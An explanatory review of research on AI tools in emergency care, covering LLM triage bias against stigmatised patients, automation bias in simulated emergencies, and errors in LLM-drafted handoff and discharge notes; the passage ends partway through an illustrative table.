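*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment in which Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used patients' outcomes to test LLMs' triage decisions. The researchers paired patients from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center records. In each pair, both patients looked equally sick on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. The researchers asked several LLMs which patient to see first, then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and asked again. They made 221,556 comparisons, covering 18 kinds of detail.

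With neutral clinical information, the models picked the right patient much more often than chance. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department made every model do worse on both hospitals' records and switch to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused such switches in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

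The researchers also compared stigmatising phrases with neutral ones for the same idea, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions". The stigmatising version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, so the wording itself must have affected the models. LLMs vary from one run to the next, so some of the switches may have been random, but chance would not make the stigmatising version worse every time. The models may still have been right to take frequent visits into account. Perhaps people who visit often are, on average, less likely to be seriously ill on any one visit, in which case a sensible model would sometimes rank them lower and sometimes be wrong.

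The problem would barely change average accuracy. Suppose a model picks the right patient 75% of the time, and 5% of patients have the frequent-visitor label. If the label lowers accuracy for those patients by the full 9.4 points, overall accuracy falls from 75% to 74.5%. A hospital choosing between two models would probably ignore a difference that small, but all the extra errors would affect the patients who come to the emergency department most often.

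The experiment's figures of 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results across the models and datasets, and the effects varied a lot between models. Choosing between two patients is also simpler than ordering a full waiting room. Still, developers could easily add this kind of test to a benchmark, because it needs only old records with known outcomes and a few changed words. The software in Taylor's study would probably be less exposed to this problem because its listed inputs don't include how often a patient has visited, but a psychiatric diagnosis could still appear among the current medical problems.

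Leaving the final decision to a nurse may not help much either. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) links the models' errors to stigmas already associated with human assessments. A nurse who has read the same label and suspects the patient is wasting her time is unlikely to overrule a recommendation that matches her own view.

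## Simulated emergencies with correct and incorrect AI advice

Simulations make it easier to measure how often nurses and doctors follow bad advice, because researchers write the advice and know which of it is wrong. On a real shift, it can take days to find that out. Researchers can also give wrong advice on purpose, which no hospital could allow with real patients.

Three experiments published in 2025 tested clinicians working with decision-support software in simulated emergencies, and two of them included wrong advice. All three measured joint performance, meaning how well the clinicians and software did together.

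### Two decisions about an injured child

When a badly injured child arrives at Children's National Hospital in Washington, the team's leaders have minutes to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim et al., 2025) tested two ways AI might help.

The researchers wrote 12 cases from the hospital's records and asked for two decisions in each, one on surgery and one on blood transfusion. Of these 24 decisions, 15 were borderline according to statistical models of the risk. A decision on surgery was correct if it matched whether the real child had received surgery. For transfusion, two physicians reviewed the charts to decide which children had needed blood, because children sometimes get blood unnecessarily or die before they can get it.

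Participants listened to a recorded report, first from the ambulance crew and then from the clinician examining the child. The recording lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants could answer at any point until 30 seconds after it ended.

| Condition | Cases | What participants had |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | The report and a monitor with vital signs |
| Information | 3 | The same, plus a display that collected the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones |
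| Information and recommendation | 6 | The same display, plus a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision once the report ended |

The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. Each participant got 12 recommendations, 9 right and 3 wrong. Participants knew the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems took part, 20 from surgery, 10 from emergency medicine and 5 from critical care. After excluding one whose videos had failed, the researchers had 816 decisions to analyse. The cases were hard enough that participants were right only about 56% of the time without AI, compared with about 65% with recommendations. The adjusted odds of a right decision were 1.80 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98),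 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither type of display slowed participants down.

It is less clear whether the recommendations caused the improvement. The difference between the two AI conditions was not statistically significant, and in a third of the decisions in the recommendation condition, participants had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

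Participants who settled on an answer during the report were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% in the information condition, although the two displays were the same until the report ended. The 64% figure is slightly high because it leaves out people who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, but there were only 16 of them. Chance probably explains some of the remaining difference.

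### What clinicians did with wrong recommendations

The clearest test is what happened when someone had already chosen an answer and then saw a recommendation that contradicted it.

| Answer before the recommendation | Recommendation | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Right | Wrong | 2 of 31 (6%) |

These clinicians were hard to mislead, but they also kept 51 of the 66 wrong answers that the system had contradicted. In another 12 decisions, the participant had no answer yet when a wrong recommendation appeared, and six of the final answers were right and six were wrong.

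Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and incorrect recommendations (P = 0.47). That comparison includes decisions where participants moved on before seeing the recommendation. When participants did see it, their final answer was correct in 132 of 203 decisions (65%) with a correct recommendation and in 36 of 71 (51%) with an incorrect one. This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers put all the incorrect recommendations on borderline decisions, which participants found harder anyway.

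Showing the recommendation earlier would probably give it more influence, whether it is right or wrong. The recommendation would also be less accurate, because the system would have fewer findings to use. If it is shown only after the full examination, the team may already have sent for blood.

The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted AI recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician thought that even a wrong recommendation was useful, because it made them stop and think. A surgeon found it "discomfiting" to disagree with the system and didn't know whose judgment it had learned from. Several worried about the legal consequences of overruling it, and one surgical resident expected to be more afraid of doing so with a real patient.

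Participants worried much less about the information display, which one called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues are less sure, because the display marked abnormal findings but didn't show which findings nobody had collected yet, so it could draw attention away from a missing test. If clinicians see such a display as neutral, they may check it less carefully than they would a recommendation.

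### A diagnostic screen in the operating theatre

Participants in the trauma experiment made decisions alone, whereas real teams talk them through. For *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (2025), Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues filmed 14 teams of one anaesthetist and one nurse in a full-scale simulation at a German teaching hospital.

Each team took over care of a manikin during an appendix operation. Two minutes later, its heart rate rose and its oxygen level fell. The cause was malignant hyperthermia, a rare inherited reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs that can become life-threatening within minutes. Its early signs fit many other problems, so it is easy to miss. The team had to stop the anaesthetic gas and give the antidote, dantrolene.

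Seven teams had a touchscreen called Cassandra above the patient. When someone entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed its symptoms in order of importance, along with the six most likely alternatives. Symptoms that were present appeared as green boxes. Cassandra was a prototype, and a researcher in the next room updated it by hand to match the manikin's condition.

The teams without Cassandra mostly settled on a diagnosis early. Some didn't order a blood gas test first, which would have made the diagnosis more reliable. The anaesthetist often phoned a senior physician, but in five of six teams the call did not influence the decision, because the anaesthetist had already decided. The nurse could hear only one side of the conversation and took no part in it.

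The teams with Cassandra went through the symptoms one by one, usually in the order on the screen, and discussed the alternatives aloud. All seven ordered the blood test. They tended to phone the senior physician later, mainly to report the diagnosis and ask for more staff. The nurses also had more say. In one team, the anaesthetist was still considering sepsis when the nurse pointed at the screen, counted the green boxes for malignant hyperthermia and compared them with those for the other diagnoses. The anaesthetist then committed to treatment.

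Nurses with Cassandra averaged 7.7 on a standard workload questionnaire, while nurses without it averaged 10.7. Higher scores mean more work and frustration. The anaesthetists' scores did not differ significantly.

Nurses could follow the reasoning and join in, which is useful because a nurse who can speak up is a check on the doctor. However, both were taking their list of symptoms from the same screen. Counting boxes is also a crude way to judge probability, because one unusual sign can be stronger evidence than several common ones. The count favoured the right answer in this scenario, and Wolf and colleagues did not test what a team would do if it favoured the wrong one.

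Teams with Cassandra took an average of 545 seconds to order dantrolene, and those without it took 519. With seven teams in each group, the data are compatible with Cassandra making teams anything from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

The videos showed a delay that these times don't capture. Teams without Cassandra often turned off the anaesthetic gas very quickly, while still unsure of the diagnosis. Teams with Cassandra turned it off later because they wanted to get the diagnosis right first. There was little reason to wait, since switching to another anaesthetic does no harm if the suspicion is wrong and removes the cause if it is right.

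In effect, Cassandra replaced experienced staff's recognition-primed decisions with something closer to the textbook method of listing and comparing options. The quick approach worked well here partly because the first guess was correct. If it had been wrong, the systematic check might well have helped the teams correct it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the screen should list harmless first steps beside the symptoms, so that teams can act while they think. A benchmark that scored Cassandra's list of diagnoses would not have shown that this was needed.

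### Misleading predictions about deteriorating patients

In the third experiment, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how people respond to a model whose predictions range from very good to very bad. They describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

In one study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. They saw vital signs and laboratory results and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They made these ratings under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

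Participants performed well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about those who weren't. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% if the measure is the gap between the two groups' ratings. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for patients who are fine, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% loss closes it, so the average ratings no longer separate the two groups. A 120% loss reverses it, so emergencies are rated 0.6 points lower on average than patients who are fine.

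The model also failed on cases that participants handled easily by themselves. Participants mostly missed these errors, even though they knew enough to catch them. Morey and his co-authors think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They don't blame laziness or deliberate delegation.

An average could hide these effects. The midpoints of the two ranges are a 60% gain with good predictions and a 108% loss with bad ones. At those values, a model that was right for nine patients in ten would improve average performance by roughly 43%, and a hospital would probably be pleased with it. But for the other one in ten, its nurses would do slightly worse than if they had assigned their ratings at random.

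The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The study used only ten cases, so the results at the extremes probably depend on very few patients. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for differences in experience, but the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how much better experienced staff would resist incorrect AI advice.

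### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on bad advice, for example by transfusing a child who doesn't need blood. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the software gave no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers documented both kinds of error with older, non-AI systems in aviation and other monitoring work.

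One influential explanation is that people have limited attention and spend less of it on checking a machine they expect to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey argued this in a 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People are especially likely to skip the check when they have a lot else to think about, as emergency staff usually do.

Time pressure has a less consistent effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence as ambiguous. Two experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues cite may explain why. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people first decided for themselves, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's advice. In both experiments, people with less time were more likely to keep the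 first answer. Time pressure may therefore increase automation bias when the AI answers first, and under-reliance, the tendency to dismiss correct advice, when the clinician does.

The timing of the AI advice could account for much of the difference between the trauma clinicians and the nursing students. The clinicians had usually chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared, while the students seem to have seen the prediction as they formed their first impression. The clinicians were also far more experienced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of experience.

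Under-reliance attracts less attention because the result is the same as not having the software, but it can waste most of a good model's potential benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone did well on diagnosis, yet doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources.

Explanations meant to show people when to trust the software, a common proposal for both problems, have had disappointing results. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, clinicians became less accurate when given recommendations from a deliberately biased model, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the Ohio State experiment, the annotations sometimes highlighted data that didn't support the prediction, but participants still followed it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which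 Rayo said overrode everything else.

An explanation can help only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and often it doesn't. If a model mistakes a leaking aneurysm for a kidney stone, its explanation can accurately cite the pain in the patient's side and the stone he had ten years ago. Reading an explanation also takes time that emergency staff may not have. Some studies that Mastrianni and colleagues reviewed found that explanations increased providers' confidence in a system even when the providers thought the explanations were poor. Others found that explanations reduced over-reliance. The effect seems to depend on both the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

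Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduces automation bias. But it also makes them less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, and they tend to find such systems less useful.

### How a more accurate model can lead to worse results

If people check a model less as it improves, a more accurate model can make the team perform worse. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that warn of emergencies. Model A detects 90% of them and model B detects 95%. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients with emergencies. The figures for the staff are invented.

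| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the model flags | 900 | 950 |
| Flagged patients whom staff treat in time (98%) | 882 | 931 |
| Emergencies the model misses | 100 | 50 |
| Missed patients whom staff would have spotted unaided (90%) | 90 | 45 |
| Share of those whom staff overlook because the model is silent | 20% | 80% |
| Missed patients whom staff still spot | 72 | 9 |
| **Total treated in time** | **954** | **940** |

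Model B misses half as many emergencies as model A, so it would score higher on any benchmark that tests the models alone. But model B is so reliable that staff have mostly stopped checking the patients it doesn't flag, while model A is wrong often enough that they still check. As a result, 60 patients go without timely treatment with model B, compared with 46 with model A.

If staff alone would have spotted 850 of the 1,000, using either model is still much better than using no AI. With everything else the same, Model B would lead to fewer missed patients than the other model if staff overlooked fewer than about 49% of the patients they would have spotted, instead of 80%. So higher accuracy makes results worse only if staff vigilance falls faster than the model's error rate.

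The example assumes that the model misses patients whom people find easy to spot, as in the Ohio State experiment. If it missed only patients whom nobody would have spotted, the lack of an alert could not lead staff to abandon a correct judgement, and model B would be better however much they relied on it.

There is some evidence that people do relax in this way. Harvard University describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with either a better or a worse AI. Those with the worse AI spent longer on each application and learned the AI's weaknesses, while those with the better AI worked faster and delegated more. Recruitment is different work with lower stakes, but emergency staff have at least as much reason to save time.

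A pathology trial suggests that the total harm from wrong advice can still be small. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. Their diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect. Overall, the model improved far more diagnoses than it worsened.

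The pathologists were wrong without help in at least 81 of the 120 readings, so they were right in at most 39. With the model's advice, they got 12 of those wrong, or at least 31%. The harm was small because the model was seldom wrong and, when it was, the pathologists were usually wrong without it too, not because they were especially good at resisting its advice.

### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State researchers developed joint activity testing, a method for finding such weaknesses before a system goes into use. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as measuring how well people and the machine perform together as the challenge increases.

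The testers choose cases that range from easy to very hard for the people, the machine or both, including some in which the machine does well, some in which it is mediocre and some in which it fails. People then work through the cases with and without the machine. The testers plot joint performance against the level of challenge instead of averaging the results into one number. A gentle decline means the team is coping as the cases get harder, while a collapse means the system is brittle, and the graph shows the level of challenge at which it occurs.

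For instance, two systems might both raise average performance by 20%, but staff might do a little better on nearly every case with one, and much better on most cases but far worse on a few with the other. The graph would show this difference immediately. Morey and Rayo also hope that its shape will help testers predict how a team would respond to untested situations, though this requires those situations to be difficult in a similar way.

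Testing every system this way would be expensive because it takes specialist planning and many participants. It is also much slower than running a model on stored cases. Most of the laboratory's other projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. The team is building software to speed up the tests so that developers can run them while a system is still easy to change. Developers who find a failure may be tempted to fix only that error. Morey and his co-authors think it is more important to help staff notice and recover from errors in general, since no test will find them all.

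### From the simulator to a real shift

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. The nursing students had only a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward who doubts a reassuring score can look at the patient, ask a colleague or retake the blood pressure. The researchers also included misleading predictions on purpose, so the experiment shows the effect of a bad prediction but not how often one would occur. Participants also had little time to get used to the software. After a few weeks, staff might learn that it does badly with some patients, such as those who have just had surgery.

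Other features of the study probably make people look more careful than they would be at work. Mastrianni's participants knew they were being tested, had been warned that the system could be wrong, and saw it make mistakes a quarter of the time. They had one patient at a time and no interruptions. Staff would have less reason to check a system that is wrong once in 50 times, and less opportunity to check it on a night with 12 patients waiting.

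Simulations are therefore better at revealing how a team might fail than at estimating how many patients would be harmed. The delay in turning off the gas, for example, came from the way the screen directed the team's attention. A screen with the same design could well do this in a real operating theatre, but seven teams in one crisis can't show how long the delay would be or how often it would matter.

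Results from real wards look much more favourable. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) is an observational study of 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. Patients whose care teams received a model's warnings had a risk of serious escalation (an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) that was 10.4 percentage points lower. A larger, randomised trial tested CONCERN, an early warning system, in 74 clinical units. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system, across 60,893 hospital stays.

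According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN calculates its hourly score from how often and when nurses check on a patient, because nurses tend to look in more often when something worries them. The score mainly alerts the rest of the team to the nurse's concern, so it is probably less likely than the model in the Ohio State experiment to lead that nurse to dismiss it. It could still give false reassurance about a patient nobody has had time to check.

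These results are consistent with the simulations, because they combine patients for whom the score was right with those for whom it was wrong. Deaths would fall by 35.6% whether a system prevented 35.6 of every 100 and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 4.4.

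## Handoff notes and discharge documents written by AI

A handoff is the transfer of responsibility for a patient, with information about them, from one clinician or team to another. A nurse who doubts a warning score can go and look at the patient, but a doctor who takes over a colleague's patient has to rely at first on what the colleague passes on. An emergency patient may be handed off several times in a day: from the ambulance crew to a nurse, from one emergency doctor to the next, and then either to a ward or, with a discharge document, back to their family and their own doctor. LLMs can now draft the written part of most of these handoffs.

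### What a handoff does besides passing on facts

Suppose the doctor in the aneurysm example had finished her shift at 14:30, before anyone mentioned that the man had nearly fainted. Her note would accurately say that he was 68, had pain in his left side and a previous kidney stone, and was waiting for a scan. Talking to the next doctor, she might add that the painkiller hadn't helped as much as it should have, and he might ask whether she had thought about the aorta. They would also agree on who would follow up on the scan, so that it wasn't missed because each thought the other was doing it.

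Handoffs from emergency departments to wards are especially difficult. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) summarise research on why in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. The diagnosis is often uncertain, the plan is still changing and staff are short of time. They often hand over verbally with no fixed structure, even in hospitals that have a formal system. Researchers have linked poor handoffs of this kind to adverse events, and the improvement clinicians most often suggest is an electronic tool.

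The best-known evidence that better handoffs make care safer comes from children's wards. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced the I-PASS programme at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. Residents learned to cover five things for every patient, in writing and in conversation. The table shows them for the man with pain in his side.

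| I-PASS element | Example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable, but keep an eye on him |
| Patient summary | Aged 68, pain in the left side, previous kidney stone, blood pressure 146/85 |
| Action list | Chase the scan and check whether the painkiller has worked |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If he faints or his blood pressure drops, think of the aorta and do an ultrasound |
| Synthesis by receiver | The new doctor repeats the plan in his own words and asks questions |

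The sender can express doubt in the fourth element, and the receiver must respond in the fifth. An LLM can draft the first four elements from a good record, but the fifth requires an exchange between two people.

Research nurses looked for errors in 10,740 admissions, over six months before the programme and the same six months of the year after it.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
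|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by an error | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

That is one fewer preventable injury for about every 70 admissions. The harm in the last row hardly changed, which is a useful check because better handoffs shouldn't affect it. Conversations took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

The study had no comparison wards, however, and the nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. The benefit was also uneven across hospitals. Based on each hospital's counts, the two with the highest initial error rates account for about two-thirds of the total fall in errors, while three had no significant change even though their handoffs improved. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the team later introduced I-PASS at 32 hospitals, including some for adults, and again reported a large reduction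 in harm.

I-PASS combined training, observation, posters, documents and conversations, so the study can't show which part produced the benefit. A hospital that automates the document can't assume it will get the same benefit. Automation could also have saved only a modest amount of time on those wards, because residents spent 1.3% to 1.6% of a 24-hour period, or about 20 minutes, writing the handoff document.

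### Notes that scored well on word overlap

Hartman's team built a system to write the notes that accompany patients from a New York hospital's emergency department to its wards. The system used simple rules to copy in laboratory results and vital signs. A small version of Llama 2, trained on 1,500 of the hospital's records, wrote the history and the plan. The researchers compared the system's notes with physicians' notes, first with automatic text scores and then by having three emergency physicians rate both notes for 50 patients.

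| Measure | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs shared with a reference note) | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| SCALE (consistency with the source records) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness, out of 5 | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety, out of 5 | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's notes scored much higher on the automatic metrics, but the physicians preferred the human notes on every point. This can happen because ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a draft shares with a reference note. Suppose the reference says "kidney stone likely but aneurysm not ruled out", which has seven pairs. A draft that says "kidney stone likely but aneurysm ruled out" shares five of them, although the error could kill the patient. A draft that says "probably a stone, though an aneurysm is still possible" is correct but shares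 none.

SCALE has a different weakness. Physicians often added things they knew that weren't in the source notes, and SCALE counted these additions against them. The ward may need some of this information, such as a daughter's remark that her father isn't himself today.

The three physicians who rated safety imagined that the ward received the model's note unedited. In 13 of 150 ratings (8.7%), they judged that missing information could have led to significant harm, and in 11 (7.3%) they judged that faulty logic could have. They gave no physician-written note such a rating for either problem, and they expected no life-threatening errors from either kind of note. They reported hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up, in only five ratings and judged the risk from these to be mild at most. The raters had helped to design the system and clean its training data, so any bias would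 probably have favoured the model, which makes their lower ratings of its notes more convincing.

A better evaluation revealed the problem before any patient was exposed to it, but experts spent more than 200 hours preparing the data and rating the notes. A hospital would have to repeat the ratings whenever the model changed.

### Newer models and blinded readers

Llama 2 came out in 2023, and newer models write much better notes. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the "one-liner", the sentence an emergency doctor writes to sum up who the patient is and why they came. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared the model's sentence with the original doctor's for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. They rated the model's higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness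 (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 against 3.21).

When asked which sentence they preferred, they chose the model's 50 times and the doctor's 38 times, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's sentence 57% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 67%. Because that interval includes 50%, they may not have preferred the model's sentences overall.

The comparison also favoured the model. The model wrote its sentence from notes of the patient's last hospital stay, and the reviewers checked both sentences against those notes, although the original doctor had met the patient. One reviewer marked down a sentence because "She's not actually on oxygen", but the notes couldn't show whether she had started using it since that stay. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the doctor's sentence gave a different main complaint, and they still regard the model's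 advantage as an upper limit.

In early attempts, the model presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. These errors matter in emergency care because a normal heart tracing from last year, reported as current, could wrongly reassure a doctor about today's chest pain. Showing the model three similar examples made the errors much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

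Results from other parts of the hospital are similar. Imperial College London describes a blinded study of 1,294 hospital stays in which doctors approved 92% of AI-generated discharge summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of clinicians' summaries. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that nurses who reviewed 117 AI summaries of children's operations found that the summaries could make surgeons' notes clearer, but had doubts about their accuracy and timeliness. Any summary of a record can be out of date, because the patient's condition may have changed since the last entry.

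I think these studies are encouraging evidence about the quality of the writing. They are weaker evidence about errors, because a reader can lower a score only for the errors they notice.

### What happens when physicians edit a draft

Most hospitals expect a clinician to check the draft before it becomes part of the record. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, measured the effect of this check. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. An hour later, they edited an LLM's drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each was produced.

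| Average rating out of 5 | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts shorter and slightly worse on completeness and correctness. The physicians probably cut some details that they thought unnecessary but the raters wanted. However, the raters saw each unedited draft six times, so they may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first rating of a case, editing no longer made a significant difference to completeness or correctness.

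Physicians took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand and 32 seconds with an AI draft. That would save the emergency department roughly 70 minutes a day at this hospital, where its physicians discharge about 115 patients daily. But 32 seconds is hardly enough time to check a short note against the record, though it is enough to read and tidy one. The physicians had also worked through the same cases an hour earlier, which should have made both editing and spotting errors easier.

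AI drafts don't always save time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial with eye doctors in Kyoto, found that discharge summaries took 59 seconds less with a draft, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referral letters took longer with a draft than without one.

### The paediatric discharge trial

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. The trial came closer to normal work because the documents were for children who were going home. The researchers assigned 153 children either to a document assembled from standard templates or to one that an LLM drafted and a clinician checked. They analysed 117 cases, 59 with templates and 58 with drafts, so nearly a quarter of the children are missing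 from the results.

The main outcome was families' understanding of the documents, which did not improve (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The measure was whether a family's account agreed with the record, so a family that repeated a mistake in the record could count as having understood.

Clinicians edited 48 of the model's 58 drafts (83%), which could be a sign of careful checking.

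| Error in the draft | Number | Clinicians caught | Left in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that nothing in the record supported | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 95% for additions and 11% to 50% for abbreviations, though these are somewhat too narrow if several errors came from the same document.

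A doctor is likely to notice an unsupported addition, such as an appointment she never made, because it clashes with what she remembers. When the model expands an abbreviation wrongly, the result starts with the right letters and appears where she expects a medical term, so she may well read the meaning she intended into it. Automation bias could contribute, but the same doctors were good at catching additions, so they can't simply have been trusting whatever the model wrote.

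None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. This suggests that most of the wrong expansions were harmless or easy for another doctor to recognize. However, by the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 58 AI-assisted documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's health after they went home.

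### Why counting edits doesn't measure safety

Hospitals can automatically count the edits doctors make to AI drafts, but these counts are not a reliable sign of quality. Many edits can be taken as evidence that doctors are checking the drafts, and few edits as evidence that the drafts are good, so a hospital could interpret either result as favorable.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors a draft contained, partly because many edits don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved text between sections and cut repetition. A doctor who makes ten style changes but misses a wrong dose has edited more than one who fixes a draft's only mistake with a single change.

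Doctors can make fewer edits to an AI-written summary even when it contains more errors. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays written by either a physician or an LLM. They made over 20% fewer edits to the LLM's summaries, although these were 25% longer. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions as equal in overall quality, but rated the LLM's about 1 point worse on a 10-point scale for invented material, most of which was minor.

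A hospital needs to know how many of the draft's errors remain after the doctor signs it. Someone has to check both the draft and the final version against the record, as the researchers did in the paediatric trial. Clinicians in that trial caught 24 of the 44 errors in the table, but the overall rate of 55% can mislead because it is not close to the rate for either kind of error.

### Missing facts and missing doubt

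Omissions are even harder to catch, because a doctor reading the draft sees nothing wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Bains et al., 2024), GPT-4 summarised the notes of 100 emergency patients who went home, and two physicians compared each summary with the original note. They found an inaccuracy in 10% of summaries, a hallucination in 42% and an omission in 47%.

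The hallucinations were less serious than the figure suggests. Most commonly, the model filled gaps where the hospital had blacked out personal details, which wouldn't happen in practice. Many others were sensible advice that the doctor hadn't written down, such as when to come back. The omissions included a cut, a heart murmur and a concern that the patient had taken an overdose of paracetamol. A summary that left out the possible overdose would still read as complete, so the patient's own doctor would have no reason to ask about it.

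The reviewers also agreed slightly less often about omissions (91.9%) than about hallucinations (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%). Whether a summary should mention a murmur is more a matter of judgement than whether an appointment was invented. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), adds that most errors had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.57 on a scale up to 7, but three could have caused permanent harm or worse.

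Song's team also checked their 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. The facts omitted from the drafts were also missing from 21 of 36 notes the physicians had written by hand, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the facts weren't important. They may be right, but doctors forget important things too, and a doctor who would have left a fact out herself is unlikely to notice that the model has done so. The audit doesn't report how many physicians put the missing facts back.

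Summaries can also lose doubt in ways that are easy to miss. "Possible clot, awaiting scan" becomes "clot" when a few words are cut, and the shorter version reads better. One reviewer in Golchini's study found that the doctor and the model had both written that a patient had had a clot in a vein that drains the brain. Doctors had suspected one, but the final scan apparently didn't show it. So people also drop doubt when they summarize, and a model that learns from their notes may learn to do the same. A benchmark could test for this fairly easily by taking records with an unsettled diagnosis and checking whether it is still described as unsettled in the summary.

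### An illustration: one error through two handoffs

This invented case starts with a wrong expansion of the kind that clinicians mostly missed in the paediatric trial.

| Time | What happens | What the record says |
|---|---|---|
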